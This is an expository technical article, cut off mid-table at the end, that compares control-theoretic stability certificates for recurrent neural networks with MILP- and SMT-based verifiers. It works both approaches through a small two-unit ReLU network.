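# What control-theoretic certificates and solver-based verifiers can each prove about recurrent networks

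## Recurrent networks and the two ways of proving things about them

A recurrent neural network reads a sequence one step at a time and carries a list of numbers, its hidden state, from each step to the next. A feed-forward network has no such memory and computes each output from the current input alone. Engineers use recurrent networks for speech, text, sensor readings and controllers. Their memory makes them hard to check by testing, because an input that looks harmless at one step can shift the hidden state in a way that only matters fifty steps later, and no finite set of test runs covers every sequence. Methods from control theory and from the formal verification of software can prove properties that testing cannot establish. The two kinds of method tend to prove different kinds of statement.

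### The update rule

In its simplest form a recurrent network consists of two equations:

h(t+1) = φ(W h(t) + U x(t) + b)

y(t) = C h(t) + d

Here x(t) is the input at step t, h(t) is the hidden state, and y(t) is the output, which a linear readout computes from the hidden state. Training sets the matrices W, U and C and the vectors b and d, which then stay the same at every step. The hidden state has n units, and n is called the hidden dimension. The activation function φ acts on each unit separately. A common choice is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers unchanged; tanh and the sigmoid are smooth alternatives. Without φ the network would be a linear system, and textbook linear algebra would be enough to answer most questions about it.

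Bollig (2026) builds the theory in *Verification of Neural Networks* on this simple design, also known as the Elman network. The gated designs common in practice, LSTM and GRU, have longer update rules, but their next state is still a fixed function of the current state and the current input, as Bonassi, Farina and colleagues (2021) point out in *On Recurrent Neural Networks for learning-based control*.

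The property to prove depends on where the network's inputs come from. In an open loop, the inputs are a sequence supplied from outside, and a typical property is that if every input lies in one set, every output lies in another. In a closed loop, the network observes and controls an environment, and each action changes what it observes next. *Verification of RNN-Based Neural Agent-Environment Systems* (Akintunde, Kevorchian et al., 2019) gives the example of a cart on a track with positions from 0 to 100, where the property to prove is that after five steps the cart is within 10 of its starting position. This property concerns the cart, and the network's outputs matter only through their effect on it. Control engineers also use recurrent networks in a third way, as learned models of a machine, with a separate controller relying on their predictions.

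### A network with two units

A very small network is enough to show most of the differences between the methods:

a(t+1) = ReLU(0.5 a(t) + x(t))

b(t+1) = a(t)

Both units start at 0, and the input satisfies |x(t)| ≤ 1 at every step. Unit a keeps half of its old value and adds the new input. Unit b stores what a was one step earlier. The network fits the general update with zero bias, and from here on b names the second unit. (Applying ReLU to b as well would change nothing, because a is never negative.)

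The largest value a can reach is easy to work out by hand. A larger input or a larger previous value never makes the next value smaller, so the maximum occurs when x = 1 at every step. The update is then a(t+1) = 0.5 a(t) + 1. Subtracting both sides from 2 shows that the distance between a and 2 halves at each step, so the maximum after t steps is 2(1 − 0.5^t).

| Step t | Largest a(t) | Distance from 2 | Largest b(t) |
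|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 0.25 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 1.875 | 0.125 | 1.75 |
| 5 | 1.9375 | 0.0625 | 1.875 |

So a approaches 2 but stays below it at every step, because of the factor 0.5. *Verifying Recurrent Neural Networks using Invariant Inference* (Jacoby, Barrett and Katz, 2020) uses a nearly identical unit in which the factor is 1 and the inputs lie between −3 and 3. That unit carries over its whole previous value at each step, so its largest possible value after t steps is 3t. It cannot reach 16 within five steps, since its maximum is then 15, but it can reach 18 at the sixth, and no fixed upper bound holds for every number of steps.

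Three questions about the two-unit network will serve as test cases:

- Is a(3) ≤ 1.8 for every allowed input sequence?
- Is b(t) ≤ 2 at every step, for ever?
- If two input sequences differ only slightly at each step, how far apart can they drive a?

The table shows that a(3) ≤ 1.8 with 0.05 to spare, and the formula shows that b never exceeds 2. Nobody has such a table for a trained network with hundreds of units, so a general method has to reach its answers another way. In this example, comparing those answers with the exact maxima shows how close they are.

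The claim a(3) ≤ 1.8 is a bounded property because it covers a fixed number of steps, called the horizon T (here, T = 3). The claim b ≤ 2 is unbounded because it covers all steps, so checking the first thousand does not prove it. Knowing only that b is at most 2 now also gives no information about b one step later, because the next value of b comes entirely from a. The question about small input changes compares two runs of the network, and its answer is a number rather than yes or no.

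In theory, unbounded properties are much harder to verify than bounded ones. In *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents*, Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti (2025) study networks in a closed loop with an environment, where piecewise-linear constraints describe both the network and the environment. This class includes ReLU networks. They show that an algorithm can always settle a bounded property of such a system, but that no algorithm can settle every unbounded one. Bollig's lecture notes prove a simple case of the same limit for recurrent networks with ReLU hidden units and a sigmoid output that read strings over a finite alphabet. No algorithm can decide, for every such network, whether some string gives an output of at least one half. Both results concern whole classes of networks, and a property of a particular network can still be easy to settle, as b ≤ 2 is.

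### Sound, complete and conservative

A verification method can prove a property, find a counterexample, or return "unknown". A counterexample is a concrete input sequence that violates the property. For example, the inputs 1, 1, 1 are a counterexample to the claim a(3) ≤ 1.7, because they give a(3) = 1.75. A method is *sound* if it never reports a false property as proved. It is *complete* if, given enough time, it always ends with a proof or a counterexample.

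Soundness matters more than completeness. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, use a slightly weaker definition of completeness, which only requires a method to answer "true" whenever the property is true. They note that a heuristic search for violations trivially meets this definition if it answers "true" whenever it finds none. A "true" answer from such a search doesn't prove the property. The yearly competition for neural network verifiers also prioritizes soundness in its scoring. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report 10 points for a correct answer, none for "unknown" and minus 150 for a wrong one.

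No algorithm can decide every unbounded property, so a sound method for such properties must leave some true ones unproved. *Bounded and Unbounded Verification of RNN-Based Agents in Non-deterministic Environments*, by Hosseini and Lomuscio, therefore presents a sound and complete method for bounded properties and a sound but incomplete algorithm for unbounded ones.

*Conservatism* is the gap between what is true of a network and what a sound method can prove. Suppose a method proves only that a stays below 2 at all times. This bound is correct, and no smaller one holds for all time. But the true maximum at step 3 is 1.75, so the property a(3) ≤ 1.8 holds, yet the bound is too loose to prove it and the result is "unknown". Such gaps usually arise because the method replaces the network with something easier to analyse. Many control-theoretic methods replace the activation function with a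 quadratic inequality that it satisfies. Other functions satisfy the same inequality, so the proof must hold for all of them. *Integral Quadratic Constraints for Repeated ReLU* (Vahedi Noori, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes these constraints as conservative in general. Many fast verification tools lose some precision because they pass ranges of possible values through the network.

All of these guarantees apply to the network's equations in exact real arithmetic. A deployed network uses floating-point arithmetic, where the order of operations can affect the result. In an example from Szász and colleagues, which uses double precision with downward rounding, 2^53 + 1 − 2^53 gives 0 when evaluated from left to right, while 2^53 − 2^53 + 1 gives 1. They used such differences to build networks that behave differently from the exact model when deployed, and every verifier they tested failed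 to bound the deployed outputs correctly. Because they built these networks adversarially, the result shows what a malicious designer could hide but does not measure how often ordinary networks go wrong. A control-theoretic certificate for the exact equations may also fail to hold for the deployed network.

### Three kinds of solver

Both traditions hand their hard computations to general-purpose solvers, and three kinds account for most of the work.

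A *semidefinite program* (SDP) is a convex optimisation problem whose constraints require a symmetric matrix to be positive or negative definite. The matrix has to depend linearly on the unknowns. Such a constraint is a linear matrix inequality (LMI), and *Generalization Analysis and Method for Domain Generalization* (2026) gives its general form, here with the unknown numbers written as p:

F₀ + p₁F₁ + … + pₖFₖ ≻ 0

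The matrices F are known and symmetric, and the sign ≻ 0 means that the sum is positive definite. Because the problem is convex, the solver doesn't have to search through separate cases and cannot get stuck at a solution that is only locally best. The unknowns in the condition that Vahedi Noori and colleagues use include a matrix P and a number γ². Any solution proves that the state returns to zero when there is no input. It also proves that, when the initial state is zero, the output measured over the whole sequence is at most γ times as large as the input. If the solver finds no solution, the network may still be stable, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

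A *mixed-integer linear program* (MILP) is a linear optimisation problem in which some variables have to take whole-number values. The whole numbers make it possible to describe ReLU exactly, with an encoding that *Verification of Neural Network Behaviour* (2019) sets out. Take one step of unit a. Let z = 0.5a + x be the number that enters the ReLU, which lies between −1 and 2, let w be the number that comes out, and let r be either 0 or 1. Four inequalities then do the job:

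w ≥ z,  w ≥ 0,  w ≤ 2r,  w ≤ z + (1 − r)

Setting r = 1 forces w = z, and setting r = 0 forces w = 0. Three copies of these inequalities, one for each step, describe every way of reaching a(3). A solver that maximises a(3) under them returns 1.75, which proves a(3) ≤ 1.8. This encoding needs one binary variable for each ReLU at each step.

An *SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver* decides whether any choice of numbers makes a logical formula true. It combines a search through the formula's either-or choices with a procedure for the arithmetic, such as the simplex method from linear programming when the inequalities are linear. To prove a property, the user gives the solver its negation. In the example, the formula contains the three updates, the limits on the inputs and the condition a(3) > 1.8. No numbers satisfy it, so the property holds. If 1.8 is replaced with 1.7, the formula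 has solutions, and the solver returns one as a counterexample.

### Where the two traditions began

Control theory began with questions about behaviour over time, such as whether a system left to itself settles down and how strongly it amplifies a disturbance. It treats a recurrent network as a linear system in feedback with its activation functions, and looks for a *control-theoretic certificate*, a single function, matrix or set that covers every allowed input and every step. Such certificates establish properties like contraction (two runs under the same input approach each other at a fixed geometric rate) and bounds on the gain (the largest ratio of output size to input size). The question about small input changes is of this kind. The makers of *solver-based verifiers* began with a different question, stated by Akintunde and colleagues: can the system reach a particular unwanted state?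 Their tools check one stated property at a time and return a proof or, where they can, a run that violates it, so a(3) ≤ 1.8 is a natural task for them. Most of these tools were first developed for feed-forward networks. They handle recurrent ones by unrolling, which copies the network once per time step, or by k-induction, which extends a proof about a few consecutive steps to all time. Of the thirteen tools that Ladner and colleagues describe, three list support for recurrent networks. The competition's overview of its benchmarks, which omits several that were new in 2026, includes no recurrent network.

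## The case for control-theoretic certificates

Control theorists start from the fact that people who deploy a recurrent network rarely know which inputs it will receive or how long it will run. In *Recurrent Equilibrium Networks*, Revay, Wang and Manchester (2021) argue that a stability guarantee should hold for every solution of a learned model, whatever the input and starting state, because the model exists to simulate responses to inputs that nobody has seen before. In *Contracting Implicit Recurrent Neural Networks*, Revay and Manchester (2019) take their criteria from the control theorist George Zames, who asked in 1966 that bounded inputs produce bounded outputs and that small changes in the input not have a critical effect on the output.

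Both properties concern infinitely many input sequences of unlimited length, and a certificate reduces each property to a single convex problem. The size of that problem depends on the number of units and inputs but not on the horizon T, so one solution covers runs of any length.

### From the network to a matrix inequality

The method begins by separating the linear part of the network from its activations. Let z(t) be the vector of numbers that enter the activations and w(t) the vector of numbers that come out. With the biases set to zero for now, the network becomes

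z(t) = W h(t) + U x(t)

w(t) = φ(z(t))

h(t+1) = w(t)

y(t) = C h(t)

Only the equation with φ is nonlinear. The other three describe a linear system that outputs z to the activations and takes w back as input. Control engineers studied this arrangement, known as a Lurye system, long before they applied it to neural networks. A linear machine with a recurrent network as its controller has the same form, so the same proof works for closed loops.

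The next step replaces φ with an inequality. For ReLU and tanh, the output w of a unit always lies between 0 and its input z, which means that w(z − w) ≥ 0. Multiplying each unit's inequality by a non-negative weight and adding the results gives

wᵀΛ(z − w) ≥ 0

where Λ is a diagonal matrix that holds the weights. This is a quadratic constraint, and others can be added to it. Vahedi Noori, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Stability and Performance Analysis of Discrete-Time ReLU Recurrent Neural Networks*, start from three facts about ReLU: its output is never negative, its output is never below its input, and w(z − w) is exactly zero. Multiplying such facts for different pairs of units produces many further quadratic constraints.

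The proof also needs a way to measure the hidden state. Take V(h) = hᵀPh, where P is a positive definite matrix that the solver will choose. V is a weighted squared length, and engineers often think of it as energy stored in the network. The aim is to prove the *dissipation inequality*

V(h(t+1)) − V(h(t)) + |y(t)|² ≤ γ²|x(t)|²

at every step. The increase in stored energy plus the energy of the output then never exceeds γ² times the energy of the input.

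This inequality would fail if w could be any vector at all, but it only has to hold for vectors w that the activations can produce. The quadratic constraint brings in that restriction. It is enough to show that, for every combination of h, w and x other than all zeros,

V(h(t+1)) − V(h(t)) + |y|² − γ²|x|² + 2wᵀΛ(z − w) < 0

The last term is never negative in the real network, so dropping it leaves a true statement, which is the dissipation inequality. Everything on the left is quadratic in h, w and x. After substituting the network's equations, the condition therefore requires one symmetric matrix to be negative definite:

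| | h | w | x |
|---|---|---|---|
| h | CᵀC − P | WᵀΛ | 0 |
| w | ΛW | P − 2Λ | ΛU |
| x | 0 | UᵀΛ | −γ²I |

This is the condition of Vahedi Noori and colleagues, applied to the plain update rule. The top-left block compares the energy stored now with the output energy, and P must exceed CᵀC. In the middle block, P is the energy stored one step later, because h(t+1) = w, and −2Λ comes from the constraint on the activations. The blocks ΛW and ΛU hold the trained weights and describe how the state and the input drive the activations. The bottom-right block accounts for the input energy. The condition is linear in the unknowns P, Λ and γ², so it is an LMI, and a solver can search for the smallest γ² that satisfies it.

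Adding up the dissipation inequality from step 0 to step T finishes the proof. The differences V(h(t+1)) − V(h(t)) cancel in pairs, leaving

V(h(T+1)) + Σ|y(t)|² ≤ V(h(0)) + γ²Σ|x(t)|²

If the network starts at h(0) = 0, the output's total energy is at most γ² times the input's for any T, so γ bounds the ratio of their square roots, which engineers call the ℓ2 gain. Stability follows because the matrix inequality is strict, which allows a small extra term ε|h(t)|² on the left. With no input, the sum of these terms is at most V(h(0)) however long the network runs, so h(t) must go to zero.

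For unit a of the two-unit network, where W = 0.5 and U = C = 1, the values P = 2, Λ = 2 and γ = 2 lie exactly on the boundary of the condition, and any γ above 2 satisfies it strictly. The dissipation inequality at the boundary is

2a(t+1)² − 2a(t)² + a(t)² ≤ 4x(t)²

The inequality is easy to check by hand. ReLU never increases a number's absolute value, so a(t+1)² ≤ (0.5a(t) + x(t))². Substituting this bound into the original inequality makes its right side minus its left side at least ½(a(t) − 2x(t))², which is never negative. The gain is therefore at most 2. No smaller bound on the gain holds, because a long run of inputs equal to 1 keeps a close to 2.

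The bound in this example is exact, but for other networks the quadratic constraint can make the bound too large. Massai, Zakwan and Ferrari-Trecate (2025) recall in *L2RU* that, for a linear system without activations, a suitable P exists if and only if the system has the bound γ. Much recent work has therefore gone into better constraints. Vahedi Noori and colleagues (2024) stack N consecutive steps into one larger step so that constraints can also link activations at different times.

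### Comparing two runs

Zames's second requirement concerns the difference between two runs. Let Δh, Δz and Δw be the differences in state, activation input and activation output. The biases cancel, so they no longer have to be zero. The constraint now comes from the activation's slope. Between any two points on the graph of ReLU or tanh, the slope is between 0 and 1, which gives ΔwᵀΛ(Δz − Δw) ≥ 0. A sigmoid also meets this condition, even though its output at zero is one half.

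If both runs receive the same input, then Δx = 0 and the property to prove is contraction. In the exact form that Revay and colleagues use, it requires

|Δh(t)| ≤ K ρ^t |Δh(0)|

for some constant K and some factor ρ below 1, for every input sequence and every pair of starting states. For the plain update rule, Gokhale, Proskurnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Contracting Neural Networks*, give a matrix condition that proves this. The following matrix must have no positive eigenvalue:

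| | Δh | Δw |
|---|---|---|
| Δh | −ρ²P | WᵀΛ |
| Δw | ΛW | P − 2Λ |

This matrix omits the earlier matrix's input and output terms and multiplies the current stored energy by ρ². The same argument gives V(Δh(t+1)) ≤ ρ²V(Δh(t)), so the distance between the runs, measured with P, shrinks at every step to at most ρ times its previous value.

The choice of P matters a great deal. In the two-unit network, two states that differ by 1 in a and agree in b can differ by 0.5 in a and 1 in b one step later. Their ordinary distance has grown from 1 to 1.12, and a test based on the size of W would fail. Now measure the difference by

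V = Δa² + (Δa − Δb/2)²

After ReLU, the new Δa is 0.5θ times the old one, for some θ between 0 and 1, and the new Δb is the old Δa. The new V is therefore 0.25(θ² + (1 − θ)²)Δa², where Δa is the old value. This is at most a quarter of the old V, so the network contracts with factor 0.5. Revay and Manchester use a similar example, a ReLU network with weight matrix rows (0.8, 1) and (0, 0.8). Its largest singular value is 1.44, so the norm test fails, but weighting the second unit ten times as heavily as the first proves contraction.

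Ordinary gated networks are not guaranteed to be contracting. *Provable State Estimation with Recurrent Models* (2026) notes that two copies of a standard GRU may never converge under the same inputs if they start from different hidden states. Its "Contracting GRU" adds a term to the update that pulls the hidden state towards zero. The paper reports a local growth rate for a trained network with 128 hidden units, computed along eight validation trajectories with 26,888 steps in total. The average was −2.18 and the worst value was −2.16; negative values mean that neighbouring states approach each other. This result supports a proof of contraction but cannot replace one, because it covers only the trajectories in the data.

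If the inputs also differ, the full three-by-three matrix applies to the differences and proves a bound on the *incremental gain*. With a diagonal Λ, as above, the matrix is the same, so the same P, Λ and γ prove both an ordinary gain and an incremental one. This fails for some of the stronger constraints that compare one unit with another. Revay and colleagues point out that the change in a unit's output depends on where the unit is on its activation curve, which can differ between units. For example, two ReLU units may receive the same change in input, and one may pass it on in full while the other stays at zero.

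For the two-unit network, the incremental gain from x to a is 2, which bounds how far apart two nearly equal input sequences can drive a. A bound for each step follows directly from the update. If the inputs never differ by more than δ, then |Δa(t+1)| ≤ 0.5|Δa(t)| + δ, so two runs that start together never differ by more than 2δ. With constant inputs of 1 and 1 − δ, the difference approaches 2δ.

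### Bounded inputs and invariant ellipsoids

An ℓ2 gain compares totals over a whole sequence. An input that keeps arriving for ever has unlimited energy, so the gain alone is a poor way to prove that the state stays small. Engineers use an invariant set for this. Suppose that |x(t)| ≤ 1 at every step, and look for an ellipsoid {h : hᵀPh ≤ 1} that the state can never leave. It is enough to find a number α between 0 and 1 with

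V(h(t+1)) ≤ αV(h(t)) + (1 − α)|x(t)|²

If V(h(t)) ≤ 1 and |x(t)| ≤ 1, the right side is at most α + (1 − α) = 1, so the next state is in the ellipsoid too. By induction, every later state is. Adding the quadratic constraint as before turns the condition into another LMI:

| | h | w | x |
|---|---|---|---|
| h | −αP | WᵀΛ | 0 |
| w | ΛW | P − 2Λ | ΛU |
| x | 0 | UᵀΛ | −(1 − α)I |

The product αP is linear in P only if α is fixed, so in practice one tries a range of values for α and solves an SDP for each. The number of SDPs still doesn't depend on the horizon.

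For unit a, α = 0.5 and P = 1/4 work. The required inequality is ¼(0.5a + x)² ≤ ⅛a² + ½x², and the right side minus the left is (a/4 − x/2)². The ellipsoid a²/4 ≤ 1 is the interval [−2, 2]. Since ReLU never returns a negative number, the interval [0, 2] is also invariant. Both units start at 0 and b copies a, so this also proves the unbounded property b ≤ 2. An ellipse around both units can give a looser bound. For example, the ellipse a²/4 + (b − a)²/4 ≤ 1 is also invariant, but it reaches b = 2.83.

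The inequality with α also covers inputs of other sizes and states outside the ellipsoid. Repeating it t times gives

V(h(t)) ≤ α^t V(h(0)) + max|x|²

where the maximum runs over all inputs so far. This is an instance of *input-to-state stability*. In the definition that Bonassi and colleagues use, the size of the state is at most the sum of two terms. One depends on the starting state and fades to zero with time; the other depends on the largest input so far and is small if that input is small. Bounded inputs therefore keep the state bounded. For unit a the statement reads |a(t)| ≤ 0.5^t|a(0)| + 2 max|x|.

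*Incremental input-to-state stability* places the same kind of bound on the difference between two runs, with the difference in starting states in the first term and the largest difference in inputs in the second. Bonassi and colleagues note that it is the stronger property. They value it because the hidden state of a network trained on input and output data usually has no physical meaning and can't be measured, so a user has no way to choose the right starting value. Under the incremental property, the effect of a wrong choice fades over time.

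### Certificates for part of the state space

So far every slope between 0 and 1 has been allowed, because somewhere in the state space a unit might have it. If the network only operates in a limited region, a narrower range is often enough. Suppose that a unit's slope stays between α and β throughout the region (α is now a slope). Then

(Δw − αΔz)(βΔz − Δw) ≥ 0

and this constraint can replace the global one. For a tanh unit with inputs between −1 and 1, the slope lies between 0.42 and 1. For a ReLU unit that is switched on everywhere in the region, α = β = 1 and the inequality forces Δw = Δz, so nothing is lost. In the two-unit network this happens if the inputs are limited to values between 0 and 1: the number entering the ReLU is never negative, and the network is simply linear.

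*Certifying Incremental Quadratic Constraints for Neural Networks via Convex Optimization* (Hashemi, Ruths and Fazlyab, 2020) turns this into a procedure for feed-forward networks. The procedure passes a box of possible values through the layers to compute a range for the input of every activation. It then derives the slope limits from those ranges and solves the LMI. One application is a linear system controlled by a neural network, for which the paper computes an invariant ellipsoid around the equilibrium.

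A regional certificate is valid only while the state stays in the region, which must be proved separately. The usual way is to pick a level c such that every state with V ≤ c lies inside the region. If V cannot rise above c from within that set, a trajectory that starts in the set never leaves it.

Some networks can only have regional certificates. For example, the single unit h(t+1) = tanh(1.5h(t)) has three equilibria, at 0 and at about ±0.858. Two runs that sit at different equilibria never approach each other, so the unit is not globally contracting under any choice of P. On the interval from 0.7 to 1, however, the update always returns a value inside the interval, and its slope is at most 0.583, so any two runs that start there converge. The unit stores one bit, the sign of its starting state. *A Nonlinear Separation Principle via Contraction Theory* (Gokhale, Proskurnikov and colleagues,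 2026) lists a unique equilibrium among the benefits of contraction, and it is a benefit for most control tasks, but a network that must remember something indefinitely cannot have a unique equilibrium.

### Networks that are stable by construction

All of this assumes a finished network, and training does not guarantee that it has a certificate. The alternative is to restrict training to networks that have one. If the LMI is overly cautious, a fixed network may fail it, which leaves the user without a proof. If training enforces the LMI, the proof always succeeds, but an overly cautious LMI may exclude more accurate networks. The resulting loss of accuracy can be measured.

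The LMI is linear in P and Λ when the weights are fixed, but during training the weights are also unknown, and products such as ΛW make the problem non-convex. Earlier methods avoided this by fixing P to be the identity, which limits the largest singular value of W to 1 and rules out networks like the two-unit example. Revay and Manchester instead rewrote the network in different coordinates, with an extra matrix E, which made the contraction condition jointly convex in the weights and the certificate. They called the result a contracting implicit RNN.

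They tested it on motion-capture data from nine people walking on flat ground and up stairs. The task was to predict the joint angles of the left leg from the movements of the other limbs, as a controller for a prosthetic leg might have to. The networks had one to three layers with 64 units each. For the participant whose results they show in detail, the contracting networks had lower errors than both unconstrained networks and networks with a limit on the singular values. Several of the unconstrained networks were unstable and had unbounded errors. Across all participants, the contracting networks did better than those with the singular-value limit in almost every case, including every case with three layers. Some of the advantage may come from the new coordinates and the weight initialisation. In a separate simulated task, unconstrained networks with the same structure trained about as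 well as the contracting ones, whereas the singular-value limit made training much worse.

In these experiments the training procedure enforced the condition through a penalty, and it raised the penalty only when the violation exceeded 0.001. *Recurrent equilibrium networks* (RENs), the design of Revay and colleagues, remove this weakness. The contraction condition requires a certain matrix H to be positive definite. Training adjusts an unconstrained matrix X, computes H = XᵀX + εI, which is positive definite for any X, and reads the network's weights off the blocks of H. For a single unit, the weight on its own previous value comes out as

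2H₂₁ / (H₁₁ + H₂₂)

Because H is positive definite, H₂₁² < H₁₁H₂₂, so this weight always lies strictly between −1 and 1. Any ordinary training algorithm can therefore change X freely, and the network stays contracting throughout training. A similar construction enforces a chosen bound γ on the incremental gain.

RENs are also more flexible than the plain update rule. Within each time step, the activations w can depend on one another through an equation the network has to solve, w = φ(D₁₁w + C₁h + D₁₂x + b), where C₁, D₁₁ and D₁₂ are further weight matrices. A deep feed-forward network is a special case of this equation. The equation must have exactly one solution, and *Contraction-Based Methods for Stable Identification and Robust Machine Learning* (2021) points out that the contraction condition already guarantees this.

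Revay and colleagues measured how much accuracy is lost by prescribing a gain bound, using vibration data from an F-16 fighter jet and networks with about 118,000 parameters. For each bound, they also searched for pairs of inputs whose difference the network amplified as much as possible. The table gives their results for RENs in which D₁₁ is strictly triangular, which allows the equation to be solved one unit at a time.

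| Prescribed bound on the incremental gain | Largest gain found by search | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8.8 | 30.0% |
| 20 | 17.5 | 25.7% |
| 40 | 36.7 | 20.1% |
| 60 | 44.9 | 18.5% |
| 100 | 60.56 | 17.2% |
| none (contracting only) | 91.0 | 16.2% |

Requiring contraction alone reduced accuracy little or not at all here. With a loose bound on the gain or none, RENs had slightly lower test errors than an LSTM with a similar number of parameters. Tightening the gain bound from 100 to 10, however, raised the error from 17.2% to 30.0%. The equation within each step improved accuracy, since an earlier contracting design without it had an error of 24%, against 16% for the REN. In return for any loss of accuracy, the network is much less sensitive. The RENs typically had about a tenth of the sensitivity of an ordinary recurrent network on this task, and about a hundredth on a second benchmark.

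RENs are slow because they solve an equation at every step. Barbara, Wang and Manchester (2025), in *R2DN*, replace that equation with a feed-forward network that never enlarges the difference between two inputs. If the linear part that feeds this network's output back to its input strictly shrinks differences, then so does every trip around the loop, and the whole recurrent network is contracting. Barbara and colleagues argue that little is lost by using this test, which looks cruder than the LMI, because training shapes both parts together and can absorb the scaling matrices that an analyst would otherwise add to make the test less strict.

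Their experiments mostly support this. The new networks ran 14.5 to 45.7 times faster than RENs of similar size. On the F-16 data, a step took 12.6 microseconds, compared with 283 for the REN. The new networks were similarly accurate on most tasks, slightly less accurate on the F-16 data and on a task that involves reading CIFAR-10 images pixel by pixel, and more accurate at estimating the state of a chemical reaction model. The comparison covers only contracting networks without a prescribed gain bound, so it does not show how well the new design works with tight bounds.

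Massai and colleagues apply the same idea to state-space models, which keep the recurrent part linear and put the nonlinear functions between layers. They give each linear part a prescribed ℓ2 gain bound γ and each nonlinear function a limit ζ on how much it can amplify. Each layer adds its result to its own input, so its gain is at most 1 + ζγ, and the product of these layer bounds is a bound on the gain of the whole model. Their construction can represent almost every square linear system that meets the bound γ. They report better accuracy than existing state-space models on a system identification benchmark.

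Researchers have since used these networks in control. *Free Parametrization of L_2-Bounded Structured State-Space Controllers for Nonlinear Control* (2026) uses the models of Massai and colleagues as controllers. *BoBDeLaN* (2026) uses RENs with a gain bound in robot control, where the guarantee holds throughout training even if the optimiser never converges. *State dimension reduction of recurrent equilibrium networks with contraction and robustness preservation* (2025) reduces the hidden dimension of trained RENs while keeping their contraction and robustness guarantees.

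### Stability and the task

Critics reply that a stable network can still do the wrong thing, and the LMI shows why. The readout C appears in it only as CᵀC, which stays the same if every entry of C changes sign. A network that steers left and one that steers right in the same situation can therefore share one certificate, with the same P, Λ and γ. The biases do not appear in the incremental conditions, although they can determine the output. In the table above, the network with the strongest guarantee also has the largest error. Bonassi and colleagues treat safety verification as an open issue, separate from the stability results they survey.

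Even in the two-unit network, the invariant interval [0, 2] is too loose to prove a(3) ≤ 1.8. Applying the inequality |a(t+1)| ≤ 0.5|a(t)| + 1 three times proves it by giving a bound of 1.75, but this calculation must be repeated for each horizon, and for larger networks it gives the same bound on the size of the state in every direction.

The best answer to the critics is that for some tasks, such as state estimation, stability is most of what the user wants. In state estimation, the network estimates a physical system's full state from measurements. If the network predicts the next state correctly when given the true current state, then the true trajectory is one of the network's own trajectories. All trajectories of a contracting network converge, so the estimate approaches the true state from any starting guess. Revay and colleagues tested this on a simulated reaction-diffusion process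 with 51 points along a line and one sensor in the middle. Starting from a wrong guess, the REN's error quickly fell to near zero, while a plain simulation of the process from the same guess did not converge to the true state.

Their theorem also covers imperfect predictions. If the one-step error never exceeds ε, the estimate eventually stays within 2ε/(1 − ρ) of the truth, multiplied by a factor that depends on P and equals 1 when P is the identity. With ρ = 0.5 and P the identity, the bound is 4ε. Contraction extends a one-step guarantee to all time, but the one-step guarantee must still be proved for every state and input in the operating range. Training only measured the error on 100,000 simulated steps.

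## The case for solver-based verifiers

Many people who use a recurrent network want to rule out one particular failure. The operator of a balancing robot wants to know that it will not tip over within the next five steps, and the owner of a voice lock wants to know that faint noise cannot make one speaker pass for another. Advocates of solver-based verifiers argue that a tool should take the requirement as the user wrote it and return either a proof or an input sequence that violates the requirement.

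A counterexample can show an engineer how a network fails. Akintunde and colleagues trained a network with 16 hidden units to keep a simulated pendulum upright by choosing, at each step, between two equal pushes, one left and one right. They then checked whether a pendulum that starts upright or leaning slightly to the right could end up more than a small angle to the left. For an angle of π/70 (about 2.6 degrees) and three steps, the solver found a run in which it does. The pendulum starts upright and at rest, the network pushes it the same way at every step, and it ends beyond the limit and still falling. An engineer can see that the network never pushes back during this run, then retrain it and check again.

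Scientific questions can take the same form. *Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Cognitive Tasks via Reachability Analysis* (Zhang, Shinn and colleagues) studies a network with seven hidden units that performs a neuroscience task in which a subject watches moving dots and reports whether they drift left or right. Theories differ on whether subjects add up the evidence over time or can react to one strong sample. For the network, this becomes the precise property that a single large sample pointing against all the others never decides the choice.

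### Unrolling

A property with horizon T involves only T updates, so one can write them out one after another. For unit a of the two-unit network and T = 3, this gives

a(3) = ReLU(0.5 ReLU(0.5 ReLU(x(0)) + x(1)) + x(2))

The right-hand side is a feed-forward network with three layers and three inputs, so any verifier for feed-forward networks can work on it. Akintunde and colleagues prove that an unrolled network gives the same output as the original on every sequence of the chosen length. They prove this for two arrangements, which differ in how later inputs reach the layers that use them. With *input on start*, the first layer multiplies every input by U, and the layers pass the results forward until they are used. With *input on demand*, the layers pass the raw inputs forward, and each layer multiplies only the one it uses. In the pendulum network, each input passed forward takes up 16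 numbers with input on start, one for each hidden unit, but only two with input on demand. For eight steps, the constraint problem had 11,130 variables with input on start and 4,970 with input on demand.

In a closed loop, this procedure repeats work. Each action depends on all the observations so far, and the procedure unrolls the network again for every action, using one copy of the update for the first action, two for the second, and so on. Five actions take 15 copies. Hosseini and Lomuscio avoid the repetition with a recursive encoding that gives the hidden state after each step its own variables. The constraints for the next step refer back to those variables, so five actions take five copies. The encoding also handles networks with several recurrent layers.

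### How a solver handles ReLU

The unrolled network still contains ReLUs. The four inequalities that described unit a extend to any ReLU whose input z lies between a negative number l and a positive number u. With w for the output and r equal to 0 or 1 as before, they become

w ≥ z,  w ≥ 0,  w ≤ u·r,  w ≤ z − l(1 − r)

This is the *big-M* encoding, named for the common practice of using one large number M in place of u and −l. The constants must be true bounds on z, since otherwise the constraints exclude some of the network's real behaviour and make a proof invalid. Constants that are larger than necessary are safe, but they make the problem harder to solve.

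The reason is *branch and bound*, the method that MILP solvers use. The solver first lets every r take any value between 0 and 1, which leaves an ordinary linear program. In this relaxed program, w can be as large as u(z − l)/(u − l). For z = 0, where the true output is 0, this limit is 2/3 with the constants −1 and 2, and 50 with the constants −100 and 100. If the relaxed maximum is too high to settle the question, the solver picks a ReLU, tries r = 0 and r = 1 separately, and solves a tighter linear program for each.

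Checking the property a(3) ≤ 1.8 illustrates the whole process. Let r₁, r₂ and r₃ be the binary variables for the three steps, and let l = −1 and u = 2 at every step.

| Values fixed so far | Largest a(3) in the relaxed program |
|---|---|
| none | 1.926 |
| r₃ = 0 | 0 |
| r₃ = 1 | 1.889 |
| r₃ = 1, r₂ = 0 | 1 |
| r₃ = 1, r₂ = 1 | 1.833 |
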